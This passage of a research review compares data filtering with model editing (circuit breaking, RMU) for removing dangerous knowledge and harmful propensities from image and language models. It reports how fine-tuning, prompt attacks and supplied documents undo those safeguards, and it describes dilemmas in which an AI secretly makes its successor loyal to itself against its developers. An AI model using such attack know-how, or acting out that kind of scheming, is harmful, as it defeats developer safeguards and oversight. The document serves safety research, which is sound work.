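Here $t_1$ is the time needed to adapt the model, $t_2$ the time to make and check one picture, $Q$ the number of tries, and $t_{\max}$ the delay the developer wants to impose (20 years in the paper's example). A user who can't change a closed model has $t_1 = 0$, so at ten seconds a picture, a 20-year delay requires about 63 million tries. A closed model may also have output filters and other safeguards, which the experiment left out, so 12 tries is not an estimate of how easily someone could misuse a commercial service.

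Filtering gave open models essentially no protection. After Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on pictures of children, a user needed at most one more try than with an unfiltered model. The filtering still had some effect, since the children looked about three years older. The filter made no significant difference against attempts to make a model depict one particular child.

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy has limits. Their pictures all involve faces and clothed people, and abuse material is more complex than a child with glasses. A model that easily produces the proxy might produce abuse material less easily, and no legal experiment can measure the difference. The proxy gives good evidence that the filter doesn't stop a model from drawing children or combining them with something else, but weaker evidence about how useful the results would be to an offender.

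### Side effects of filtering

Filtering out one concept also removes pictures of things that often appear with it. Creţu and colleagues tested this with "playground", "mother" and "woman". After they filtered children out of the larger dataset, the model was worse at drawing playgrounds. Every picture in that dataset contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's, so the filter had probably removed most of the playgrounds. The smaller dataset included many pictures without people, and filtering it had no such effect.

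The filtered models drew mothers who looked older. On the larger dataset, the prompts "mother" and "woman" both produced more paintings and other stylised pictures, and fewer realistic ones. But in some cases the filtered models drew recognisable mothers more reliably, perhaps because fewer of the remaining pictures had children in them.

As with ESD, an overall quality score showed little of this. Creţu and colleagues compared the models on four sets of captioned pictures, and the score changed significantly in only two cases. They also tried detectors with fewer false alarms. This corrected the mothers' ages and made the women realistic again on the larger dataset, but it created new problems on the smaller one, with fewer recognisable playgrounds and more stylised mothers. More accurate detection can't fully solve this, because even a perfect filter for children would remove pictures of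 mothers with young children more often than pictures of mothers with grown ones.

OpenAI had met a similar problem when it filtered the data for DALL·E 2, a later image generator. To check its filters, the company trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. The filtering unintentionally changed how often women and men appeared. The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* reports that the frequency of the word "woman" changed by 14% and that of "man" by 6%, with women becoming less common. OpenAI then gave the remaining pictures of women more influence in training, and the differences shrank to about 1%. A developer can correct a side effect this way, but only after thinking to measure it.

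### If the filter were perfect

Better detectors might eventually find nearly every unwanted picture. To test what such filtering would achieve, Creţu and colleagues needed a concept that was certainly absent from a model's training data. They chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that first appeared in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. For this concept, the model is equivalent to one trained on perfectly filtered data.

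The model didn't draw Sprigatito from any prompt the researchers tried, including detailed descriptions of the character. After they fine-tuned it on pictures of Sprigatito, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 pictures. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped the model, so they repeated the experiment with the letters of the name scrambled. One version of that model could draw the character in a forest but couldn't reliably give it glasses. Another drew it with glasses in 85 of 100 pictures.

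This limits what any removal can achieve in an open image model. An edit can't remove a concept more thoroughly than leaving it out of the training data, and even a model trained without the concept learned it from a modest amount of fine-tuning. One of the main attractions of these models is that users can easily add new subjects, and that includes unwanted ones. Neither filtering nor editing has held up against someone who deliberately fine-tunes the weights.

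Filtering should have an advantage over editing when a model is later fine-tuned on harmless, unrelated pictures. Fine-tuning on dog photographs could restore the edited model's ability to draw guns because the model still had most of what it needed. A model trained without any pictures of guns would have to be taught to draw them. This is an inference, since neither Creţu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on unrelated pictures and checked whether the missing concept appeared. The advantage also depends on a nearly perfect filter. If the filter leaves half a million pictures of children in the training data, the model can already draw children before anyone fine-tunes it.

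## Which holds up better in language models?

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether further training brings out harmful capabilities in a language model when editing has hidden them, but not when data filtering has kept the model from learning them. They compared filtered and edited models, first on ordinary questions and then under several kinds of attack.

All their models had the same design and 6.9 billion parameters, and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Some learned from filtered data. The researchers made the edited models by taking the one trained on unfiltered data and applying circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal state when it processes harmful text. In a second version, they added latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal state in ways that provoke the unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them.

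### Ordinary questions

The test was the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics close to weapons knowledge. A model can do fairly well on it without knowing much biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, and all three picked the right option for 405 questions. The researchers dropped those questions and kept the other 868.

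They also made a 1,076-question version of the test that didn't show the model the list of options. They calculated the probability the model gave each of the four answers, adjusted it for the answer's length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice.

| Training data | Multiple choice (% correct) | Options hidden (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 |
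| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score slightly more than filtering did, and the score without options slightly less. Neither method reduced general knowledge much. Someone who only asked the models questions would have little reason to prefer either method.

Unfamiliarity with the exam format does not explain why the filtered model did badly. The filter might have removed examples of biology exams, so the researchers fine-tuned an unfiltered and a filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice questions from other sources. Both scores rose by about two points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

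Prompt attacks also gave mixed results. The circuit-broken models resisted better when sixteen sample questions with answers came before each test question, but the filtered models did better on average when the prompt included text that an algorithm had tuned to draw out correct answers.

### Subtracting chance

Anthropic's filtering experiment had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of training examples. Accuracy on WMDP questions was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they measure accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. Raw accuracy fell by about 9%.

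The difference comes from guessing. A model that knows nothing still gets 25% of four-way questions right, so a filter can only lower the part of the score above 25%. The share of that part which survives filtering is

$$\frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.67$$

and the filter has therefore removed about 33% of it.

If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $k + 0.25(1 - k)$. An accuracy of 33.7% corresponds to knowing 11.6% of the answers, and 30.8% to knowing 7.7%, which is a third less. Real models also have partial knowledge and can rule out bad options, so these percentages don't literally measure the share of answers a model knows.

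The 33% figure is also approximate. Chen and colleagues report each accuracy with a margin of 0.4 points. If both accuracies were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 42% of the model's lead over guessing on the 868 multiple-choice questions, and their weak filter removed 50%. Li and colleagues' edit to Zephyr-7B removed 89% of its lead, lowering its score on the full set of biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. The models and questions differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods, but they show that an edit can match or beat a filter on the day of release.

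Anthropic's filter may have had less effect partly because its developers were trying to protect useful abilities. The main drawback of stricter settings was weaker performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, and the developers chose a setting that avoided it. The unfiltered model also had little knowledge for a filter to remove. Chen and colleagues left fine-tuning attacks to future work, so their experiment is evidence about how complete the removal is, but not about whether it would withstand those attacks.

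### Fine-tuning on papers and on Wikipedia

To test durability, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP forget set, the papers they had used to build the filter. The attack therefore gave the models much of what the filter was meant to keep from them. Each model trained on the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. They ran the attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only small added matrices.

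The filtered models were still resisting fine-tuning when the experiment stopped at 305 million tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much more text of this kind an attacker would need. The researchers estimate that these models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing edits. Earlier studies had generally undone such edits within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within a few dozen.

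The researchers then repeated the procedure with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology papers. The models treated with circuit breaking could quickly answer questions about the removed subject again, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

The filtered models serve as a control, because if the Wikipedia articles had taught the relevant biology, those models should have learned it too. The circuit-broken models must therefore have retained the knowledge, and almost any further training could make it usable again. The four photographs of a dog had a similar effect on image models with guns erased. Such accidental recovery may matter more to a developer than the deliberate attack, because companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents and have no reason to test them for knowledge of viruses.

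Filtering did not perform best in every test. In one attack, the researchers added a tuned disturbance to the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, and the model with both circuit breaking and latent adversarial training resisted better. The attack failed on the filtered models when the answer options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it had raised scores through general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions rather than by uncovering hidden biology knowledge.

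Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model protected it better against this attack and the sixteen sample questions. It may also have helped slightly against fine-tuning. A developer who has filtered the data therefore has some reason to edit the model as well.

Teaching the model falsehoods was less useful, and the researchers found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. They had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rewrite the biology papers with wrong information, subtly in one version and blatantly in another, and mixed the results into the last stage of training. The models then seemed slightly slower to learn the real material under attack, but their scores before the attack often went up. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models more familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

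### Is 300 million tokens enough?

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that it is, writing that in absolute terms this "is not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. Anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computers, code and skill to run thousands more. Their attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 GPU-hours, which is about 0.2% of the time needed to train one of the models. At $2 per GPU-hour, the invented price used earlier for a similar chip, the attack would cost about $70.

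The researchers place more hope in how hard it is to find the right text. Based on what WMDP cost to make, they estimate that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. Genuinely dangerous documents should be even harder to get, and harder for an amateur to recognise.

This argument depends on how good the attacker's text has to be. If a rough collection of public papers works nearly as well as an expert one, the need for data offers very little protection. O'Brien and colleagues say this relationship is not well understood, and they did not test it. They also note that an experiment like theirs can only show that certain attacks failed. A better choice of text or training settings might have succeeded sooner.

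### Filtering in larger models

These experiments used a single model size. Rathi and Radford trained series of models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, to see how the effect of filtering changes with scale. They removed medical content from the training data, by document in some series and by token in others.

They express the effect as a compute slowdown. As developers spend more computation on training, a model's loss on medical text falls along a fairly regular curve, approximately

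$$L = kC^{-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ is the training compute, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the unfiltered models. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ has a medical loss of $L_f$. The curve gives the smaller amount of compute, $C_b$, at which an unfiltered model would have the same loss. The slowdown is $C_f / C_b$.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal, which replaces each medical token with a placeholder. After token removal, the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute.

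A factor of 7,000 does not mean that the loss is 7,000 times higher. If $L_b$ is the loss of an unfiltered model trained with the full compute $C_f$, the curve implies

$$\frac{C_f}{C_b} = \left(\frac{L_f}{L_b}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Because $\alpha$ is usually small, a modest difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. If, for illustration, $\alpha = 0.05$, a 19% higher loss corresponds to a 30-fold slowdown, and a 56% higher loss to a 7,000-fold slowdown.

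These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown therefore makes a 1.8-billion-parameter model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown makes it about as good as one with 22 million. That is smaller than the smallest model in the series, so the 7,000 figure seems to require extending the curve beyond the models they compared, and it is less certain than the ranking of the methods.

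Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. This is encouraging for developers, because a larger model might instead have made up for the missing text by learning more from what was left.

Rathi and Radford acknowledge that loss on medical text is also a somewhat unfair measure, because loss masking acts on it directly. They therefore gave their largest models medical exams too, and the filtered models scored around chance on two of them. Scores outside medicine did not drop noticeably, except slightly in biology after token filtering. In written answers to common health questions, models with token filtering scored at least ten times lower for correctness, with one attributing most adult botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

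The researchers then fine-tuned the models on medical papers from PubMed until each predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. They compared these results with RMU, the edit that pushes a model's representations of unwanted text towards a meaningless vector. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Loss masking took 3 times as many to undo, and token removal took 13 times as many.

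Before the attack, RMU had looked much stronger than token removal, with a loss on medical text about three times higher. But its loss fell steeply within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually, as expected of models learning something new.

Undoing either method took less fine-tuning in larger models, relative to their original training. But the amount fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. If that trend continues, comparisons on small models understate filtering's advantage in large ones.

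### Four fine-tuning budgets

Two further studies measured how much text it takes to undo a filter. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. Their weak filter left out the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology. Their strict filter also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Glarou and Jaggi removed medicine from models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters by discarding the most medical 20% of the training text. Both studies developed a new method and compared it with filtering and RMU.

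The table shows how much fine-tuning text on the removed subject each method withstood. Rathi and Radford report ratios, so the table sets the amount for RMU to 1.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Removed subject | Filtering | Edit | End of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology close to weapons work | 305 million tokens, the most tested | Less than a tenth of that | Fixed amount of text, then test questions |
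| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 1.5 (documents), 13 (token removal) | 1 (RMU) | Same loss as the unfiltered model |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology on Wikipedia | 85 million (weak), 92 million (strict) | 13 million (RMU) | Same loss as the unfiltered model |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.10 million | 0.15 million (RMU on top of filtering) | Same loss as the unfiltered model |

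In every study that compared filtering with an edit of an unfiltered model, filtering lasted longer, by a factor of 1.5 to more than ten. Glarou and Jaggi applied an edit, RMU, to models trained on data they had already filtered, so their larger figure for the edit doesn't contradict this. It shows that adding the edit to filtering increased durability by about half.

The absolute amounts are much harder to reconcile. Filtering withstood 85 million tokens in one study and 0.10 million in another, an 850-fold difference. Quoting only one of these figures could make filtering look either solid or nearly useless.

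### Why the amounts differ so much

Model size is not the main reason. Glarou and Jaggi also undid the filtering of a 224-million-parameter model with 0.12 million tokens. That model is close in size to the one Shilov and colleagues used, which has 254 million parameters.

A more likely reason is the kind of text, which was Wikipedia throughout Shilov and colleagues' experiments. Their filtered model had already learned how Wikipedia articles are written, so it could catch up only by learning biology. The unfiltered model was trained on about 137 million tokens of biology, and the filtered one needed 85 million to match it, or 62% as much. The model edited with RMU needed less than 10% as much, which suggests that it still contained most of the biology.

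Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on educational web pages and tested them on PubMed papers. They also fine-tuned the filtered models on PubMed papers, but not the unfiltered model, whose loss was the target. A filtered model could therefore catch up partly by learning the stock phrases and layout of research papers, without learning as much medicine. Nobody has tested this explanation separately, but other results from the same study support it.

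Fine-tuning had only a small gap to close in the filtered model. At 1.03 billion parameters, that model's loss on PubMed text was only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's, so on a typical prediction it gave the correct next token about 81% of the probability that the unfiltered model did. Each step of fine-tuning used 40,960 tokens, so 0.10 million tokens is only two or three steps. The gap that RMU opened was much larger, at 4.05, but it disappeared after about four steps.

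Matching the loss also did not restore the models' ability to answer medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on the correct answers to these questions before fine-tuning and again when each model caught up on PubMed text. The results below are for their 521-million-parameter models and show the difference in loss from an unfiltered model, so higher numbers are worse.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After catching up on PubMed text |
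|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Token filtering | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| RMU on top of document filtering | +5.35 | +1.63 |

By this measure, a few steps of fine-tuning removed nearly all of RMU's effect but left the document filter's effect intact. The filtered model even did slightly worse, perhaps because such quick fine-tuning disrupted its other abilities, which also declined a little. So 0.10 million tokens "undid" filtering for PubMed text but not for medical questions.

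This helps explain the contrast with O'Brien and colleagues, who judged their models by test questions. Loss averages over all the words in a text, many of which are easy to predict once a model has learned the style, while a test question may depend on one fact the model must have learned. Test scores are closer to what a developer cares about, but they are crude in small models, so the studies of smaller models relied on loss.

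Results also depend on the strength of the attack. Glarou and Jaggi searched for the training settings that undid each removal fastest. At 113 million parameters, filtering withstood 130,000 tokens in models trained and attacked with one optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and 270,000 with another. Shilov and colleagues made half of each fine-tuning batch unrelated text and counted only the biology tokens. Differences like these can change a result severalfold, but probably not 850-fold.

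Other edits seem to share RMU's weakness in these comparisons. Glarou and Jaggi also tried circuit breaking, plain gradient ascent, and a newer relative of NPO on finished models, and all three resisted fine-tuning less than RMU did. At 521 million parameters, adding gradient ascent to a filtered model increased the fine-tuning needed to restore the capability by only 6%.

### What small models leave open

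All four studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and their evidence about scale is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering made a bigger difference in larger models. But Glarou and Jaggi's larger filtered models needed slightly less text to catch up, with 0.13 million tokens needed at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at 1.03 billion.

Rathi and Radford warn that their trend could reverse. A capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip past a filter, or from a few examples placed in its prompt, perhaps by a search tool. They recommend studying the trend in models with more than 7 billion parameters.

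Even the largest models in these experiments were not especially capable for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, and used the rest of their budget for filtering experiments. A leading model would know much more. Filtering might therefore make it lose more knowledge, or it might know enough related biology to reconstruct the filtered material easily.

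The proxies could mislead in either direction. Medicine is a broad subject with an enormous public literature, so an attacker has plenty of text for restoring that knowledge. Detailed text on weapons work is scarcer, so real attackers might need far more effort than the researchers did. But a test of facts about viruses does not measure whether a model can plan an experiment, find out why it failed, or use software tools. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about WMDP. Filtering might remove the facts but leave those general skills, which a user could combine with facts from elsewhere.

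Proxies may also make edits look better than they would be in practice. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models invented facts about fictional people (862 facts about 100 people in one dataset) and then tried to remove some of those facts. Removal was harder when the training text had stated the unwanted facts in three different wordings instead of one, and also when unwanted facts shared a passage with facts worth keeping. It was easier when each fact had its own sentence.

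A list of separate facts is a fairly easy test for an edit, because on the real web the same fact appears in many wordings and usually next to harmless ones. However, Wu and colleagues added their facts by fine-tuning, so the results may differ for knowledge from pretraining. Paraphrasing all the facts, wanted and unwanted, also made removal work better overall.

Developers of leading models could answer some of these questions, since they can afford to train large models with and without filtering. By August 2025, several had said publicly that they filter harmful material from their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what and how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

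## When does filtering fail and editing help?

Filtering kept a model from learning facts about viruses, and restoring that knowledge by fine-tuning was far harder than undoing an edit the same way. Filtering has worked less well against abusive text. In two 2025 studies, models trained on cleaner data were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour after safety training than models whose training data included the most abusive web text.

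O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove knowledge from a model but not propensities. Knowledge here means precise facts, such as the steps of a laboratory procedure, which a model can learn only from the few documents that contain them. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as insulting people or going along with harmful requests, and it requires no special information. A model trained on novels, arguments and news reports has all the words it needs for an insult, even if its developer removed every abusive forum post. If the hypothesis is right, a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

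### Training on 4chan

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They trained every copy on the same cleaned web text, plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, up to 25% of the total.

They expected the abuse to help because of the way models store concepts. A model represents a concept as a direction in its internal vectors, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. The researchers call this entanglement and measure it for concept $i$ as

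$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. With three concepts in two dimensions, the most even arrangement gives each an entanglement of 0.5. Pushing the model one unit along one concept then moves it half a unit along another. If toxicity overlaps heavily with something harmless, such as slang, a developer can't suppress one without disturbing the other.

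In a tiny artificial model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest. As it became more common, its entanglement fell towards the average. Similarly, among the larger models, simple classifiers could detect toxic text more accurately from the 4chan-trained model's internal state than from the clean model's.

Li, Chen and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the outputs of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes, without changing its weights. They also tried fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse answers. An automatic rater scored the toxicity of the models' responses, from 0 to 100, on prompts from Toxigen, a test set about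 minority groups. The table also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when the model gets worse at predicting language in general.

| Treatment | Clean data: toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
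| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. DPO cut the 4chan model's toxicity score by almost half but barely changed the clean model's. Strong steering did a lot of damage, raising the 4chan model's loss to 3.23, which means the model gave the correct next token only about 54% of the probability it had before. Weak steering did much less damage and still left the 4chan model less toxic on Toxigen than the strongly steered clean model, though the strongly steered clean model was less toxic on a second set of prompts.

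With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, and it rose again beyond that. The models trained on 4chan posts also had more training text in total, which may have helped them a little. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weak. Prompts tuned to draw out harmful answers worked 46% of the time on the strongly steered clean model and 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model. That is a difference of 15 prompts out of 200, which could be chance.

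So a developer who releases a model without further treatment should still prefer clean data. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) also supports this. It rewrote toxic passages in a training set instead of deleting them, and the resulting models were substantially less toxic but wrote slightly worse.

### Training on safe text alone

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied a different propensity, complying with harmful requests. They scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of them. After the same safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and tested them on harmful requests again.

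The model trained on unfiltered text now complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. The one trained only on documents that scored 0 complied with 43.8%, so strict filtering had made the refusals slightly less durable. Maini and colleagues think the filtered model hadn't learned how to respond to unsafe material because it had never seen any.

The researchers got better results by changing the harmful text. They used a language model to rewrite documents with scores of 1 to 3 so that the new versions explained the harm. A web page of postcards showing lynchings, for instance, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. Adding such texts to the safe ones lowered compliance to 33.6%. For the worst documents, the researchers wrote dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and says why, which lowered compliance to 25.1%. Essays on the ethics of the same requests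 lowered it to 20.0%.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same rewritten data to test when to introduce it. They trained some models on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining and then added the rewritten data. They gave others the rewritten data from the start and trained the rest on safe text alone. With ordinary text generation, the models trained on safe text alone were the least safe straight after pretraining, and those given the rewritten data partway through were the safest. The models trained on safe text alone also seem to have learned less general knowledge. They answered 6.0% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 12.7% for models given the rewritten data from the start.

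This confirms the earlier finding but isn't independent of it, because the two teams overlap and used the same data and model design.

### Testing the distinction

O'Brien and colleagues tested their hypothesis on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 250 new requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant. It was much easier to break with a prompt that contained examples of an assistant complying. Circuit breaking, an editing method that had done much worse than filtering on biology, protected both models well.

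The result fits the hypothesis, but the biology models were four times larger and the attacks used different data, so the kind of harm wasn't the only difference. The researchers warn against assuming large models would behave the same way.

A larger experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found that filtering can weaken a propensity. The researchers tested whether stories about malicious AI make a language model behave like the machines in them. They used O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter design and filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the assistant instead of having it follow the developers' goals.

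On the main set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the bad action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice, and the filtered model chose it 31% of the time. A third model trained on unfiltered text plus a small share of invented documents, about 1% of its data, in which an AI faces a dilemma like those in the questions and behaves well. It chose the bad action 9% of the time. On questions that none of the invented documents were written to match, the three models chose the bad action 40%, 22% and 6% of the time, respectively. Combining the invented documents with filtering worked about as well as using the documents alone.

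Tice and colleagues also trained a model on invented documents about badly behaved AI. Before safety training, it chose the bad action slightly more often than the unfiltered model on the main questions. After safety training, it did so less often, much as the 4chan model became easier to improve. Filtering out bad examples therefore affected this propensity somewhat, but good examples affected it more.

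Good examples can also be introduced after pretraining. The researchers trained a finished model on another billion tokens, half of them from the invented documents. After safety training, it chose badly 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for a model that had seen such documents throughout. This late training is close to a post-hoc edit and doesn't require a new pretraining run. Average scores on seven general tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, whether the examples came early or late. All the evidence on bad choices comes from multiple-choice dilemmas, which may not predict what a model would do when given a real task.

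Filtering can also fail for knowledge if a model can work out the missing facts from what remains. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Safe Data* by building an artificial world with texts about drugs and their effects, some of them dangerous. A statement that drug B causes heart failure counts as safe, because a patient may need the warning. But the same fact in reverse order, that heart failure can be caused with drug B, counts as harmful, because it answers someone who wants to hurt another person.

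The researchers filtered out every statement of the harmful kind and trained a small model on the rest. After safety training, they asked the model how to cause harm. When they supplied the first word of its answer, it gave a harmful answer in 30.6% of cases, and after harmless fine-tuning it did so in 43.2%. The model had learned the facts in one direction from the remaining data and could use them in the other. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect brought both figures close to zero but also reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

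To fix this, they kept the side effects in the data and inserted a label, safe or unsafe, after each passage, so that the model learned to classify text as it generated it. This lowered the two figures to 7.6% and 2.2% and left accuracy on safe questions at 75.0%. The model had only 135 million parameters and its world was very simple, so the percentages are weak evidence about real chatbots. But the problem is realistic, because a description of a security flaw helps both the person repairing it and the person exploiting it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without also weakening defence.

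The distinction between knowledge and propensities is therefore only a rough guide. Filtering works best on facts that a model can't infer from the remaining text, but a model can infer some dangerous knowledge.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

A developer who has removed a subject from a model may still want the model to refuse questions about it, because a confident wrong answer can also do harm. The 4chan results suggest that filtering would make refusal harder to teach. Rathi and Radford tested this on their 1.8-billion-parameter models, whose training data they had filtered to remove medicine. They fine-tuned each model to refuse common health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested it on new examples of both.

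The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking, which leaves the medical words in the input, refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering did worst, because that model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones and so had hardly learned to tell them apart.

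Rathi and Radford attribute the success of token removal to the easiness of the task, since the model only had to distinguish words it had trained on from words it hadn't. Toxicity is harder to recognise this way because abusive sentences consist mostly of words that also appear in harmless text. A model trained on clean data was therefore still trained on those words, though not on their abusive use.

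To check this account, they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. The classifiers could separate medical from other text almost as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the small gap shrank as the models grew. The classifiers were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease, two subjects that the filter had removed. The filtered models seemed to represent medical text as unfamiliar but encode little about its content.

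The account also fits the weaker result for loss masking, since the model trained that way had read the medical words as context. It explains less well why document filtering failed. Medical passages left in other documents may have made it harder for the model to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text, but the unfiltered model had read far more medicine and still learned to refuse more selectively than the document-filtered one.

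These results are encouraging for a developer who wants to block a whole subject. They are less encouraging for one who wants a model to refuse questions about infectious disease but answer questions about neurology, because a model can't follow that rule if it can't tell the two subjects apart.

### Open-book questions

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but a user can still supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers in the forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. Each model answered them twice, once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt.

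When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, and so did the unfiltered model. The filtered models had never learned this biology, but they could understand the abstract because filtering had left their general reading ability intact, as the researchers intended.

Circuit breaking helped here. Filtered models that were also edited this way mostly failed to find the answer even when the abstract contained it. The edit acts on any text about the forbidden subject, whether the model learned the information in training or was given it in the prompt. It would presumably also stop a doctor or vaccine researcher from using the model to read papers on that subject.

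O'Brien and colleagues then combined two attacks by fine-tuning the models on the biology papers and giving them the abstracts during the test. Every defence failed, even filtering and circuit breaking together, probably because each covers a different weakness. Fine-tuning can quickly undo circuit breaking, and then nothing stops a filtered model from using the abstract.

This matters for any model that can search the web, because a search tool automatically puts documents into the prompt. A filtered model can then look up the information its developers removed, if it is public and the search finds it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model may add little in such cases, since a person could run the same search. That is true when an abstract contains the answer. A model that could combine several difficult papers and explain them to a beginner would add more, but the open-book test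 didn't measure this ability.

The risk also depends on who runs the model. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor searches and block documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could even exploit the weakness by training a filtered model and giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model that lacks a subject would have to reason about it at length in writing, which would give a monitor more text in which to spot misuse. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can supply any document and switch off any monitor.

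### Adding to a filter

Circuit breaking is worth adding to a filter mainly because it defends against attacks through the prompt. It did not noticeably lower the filtered models' scores on general tests.

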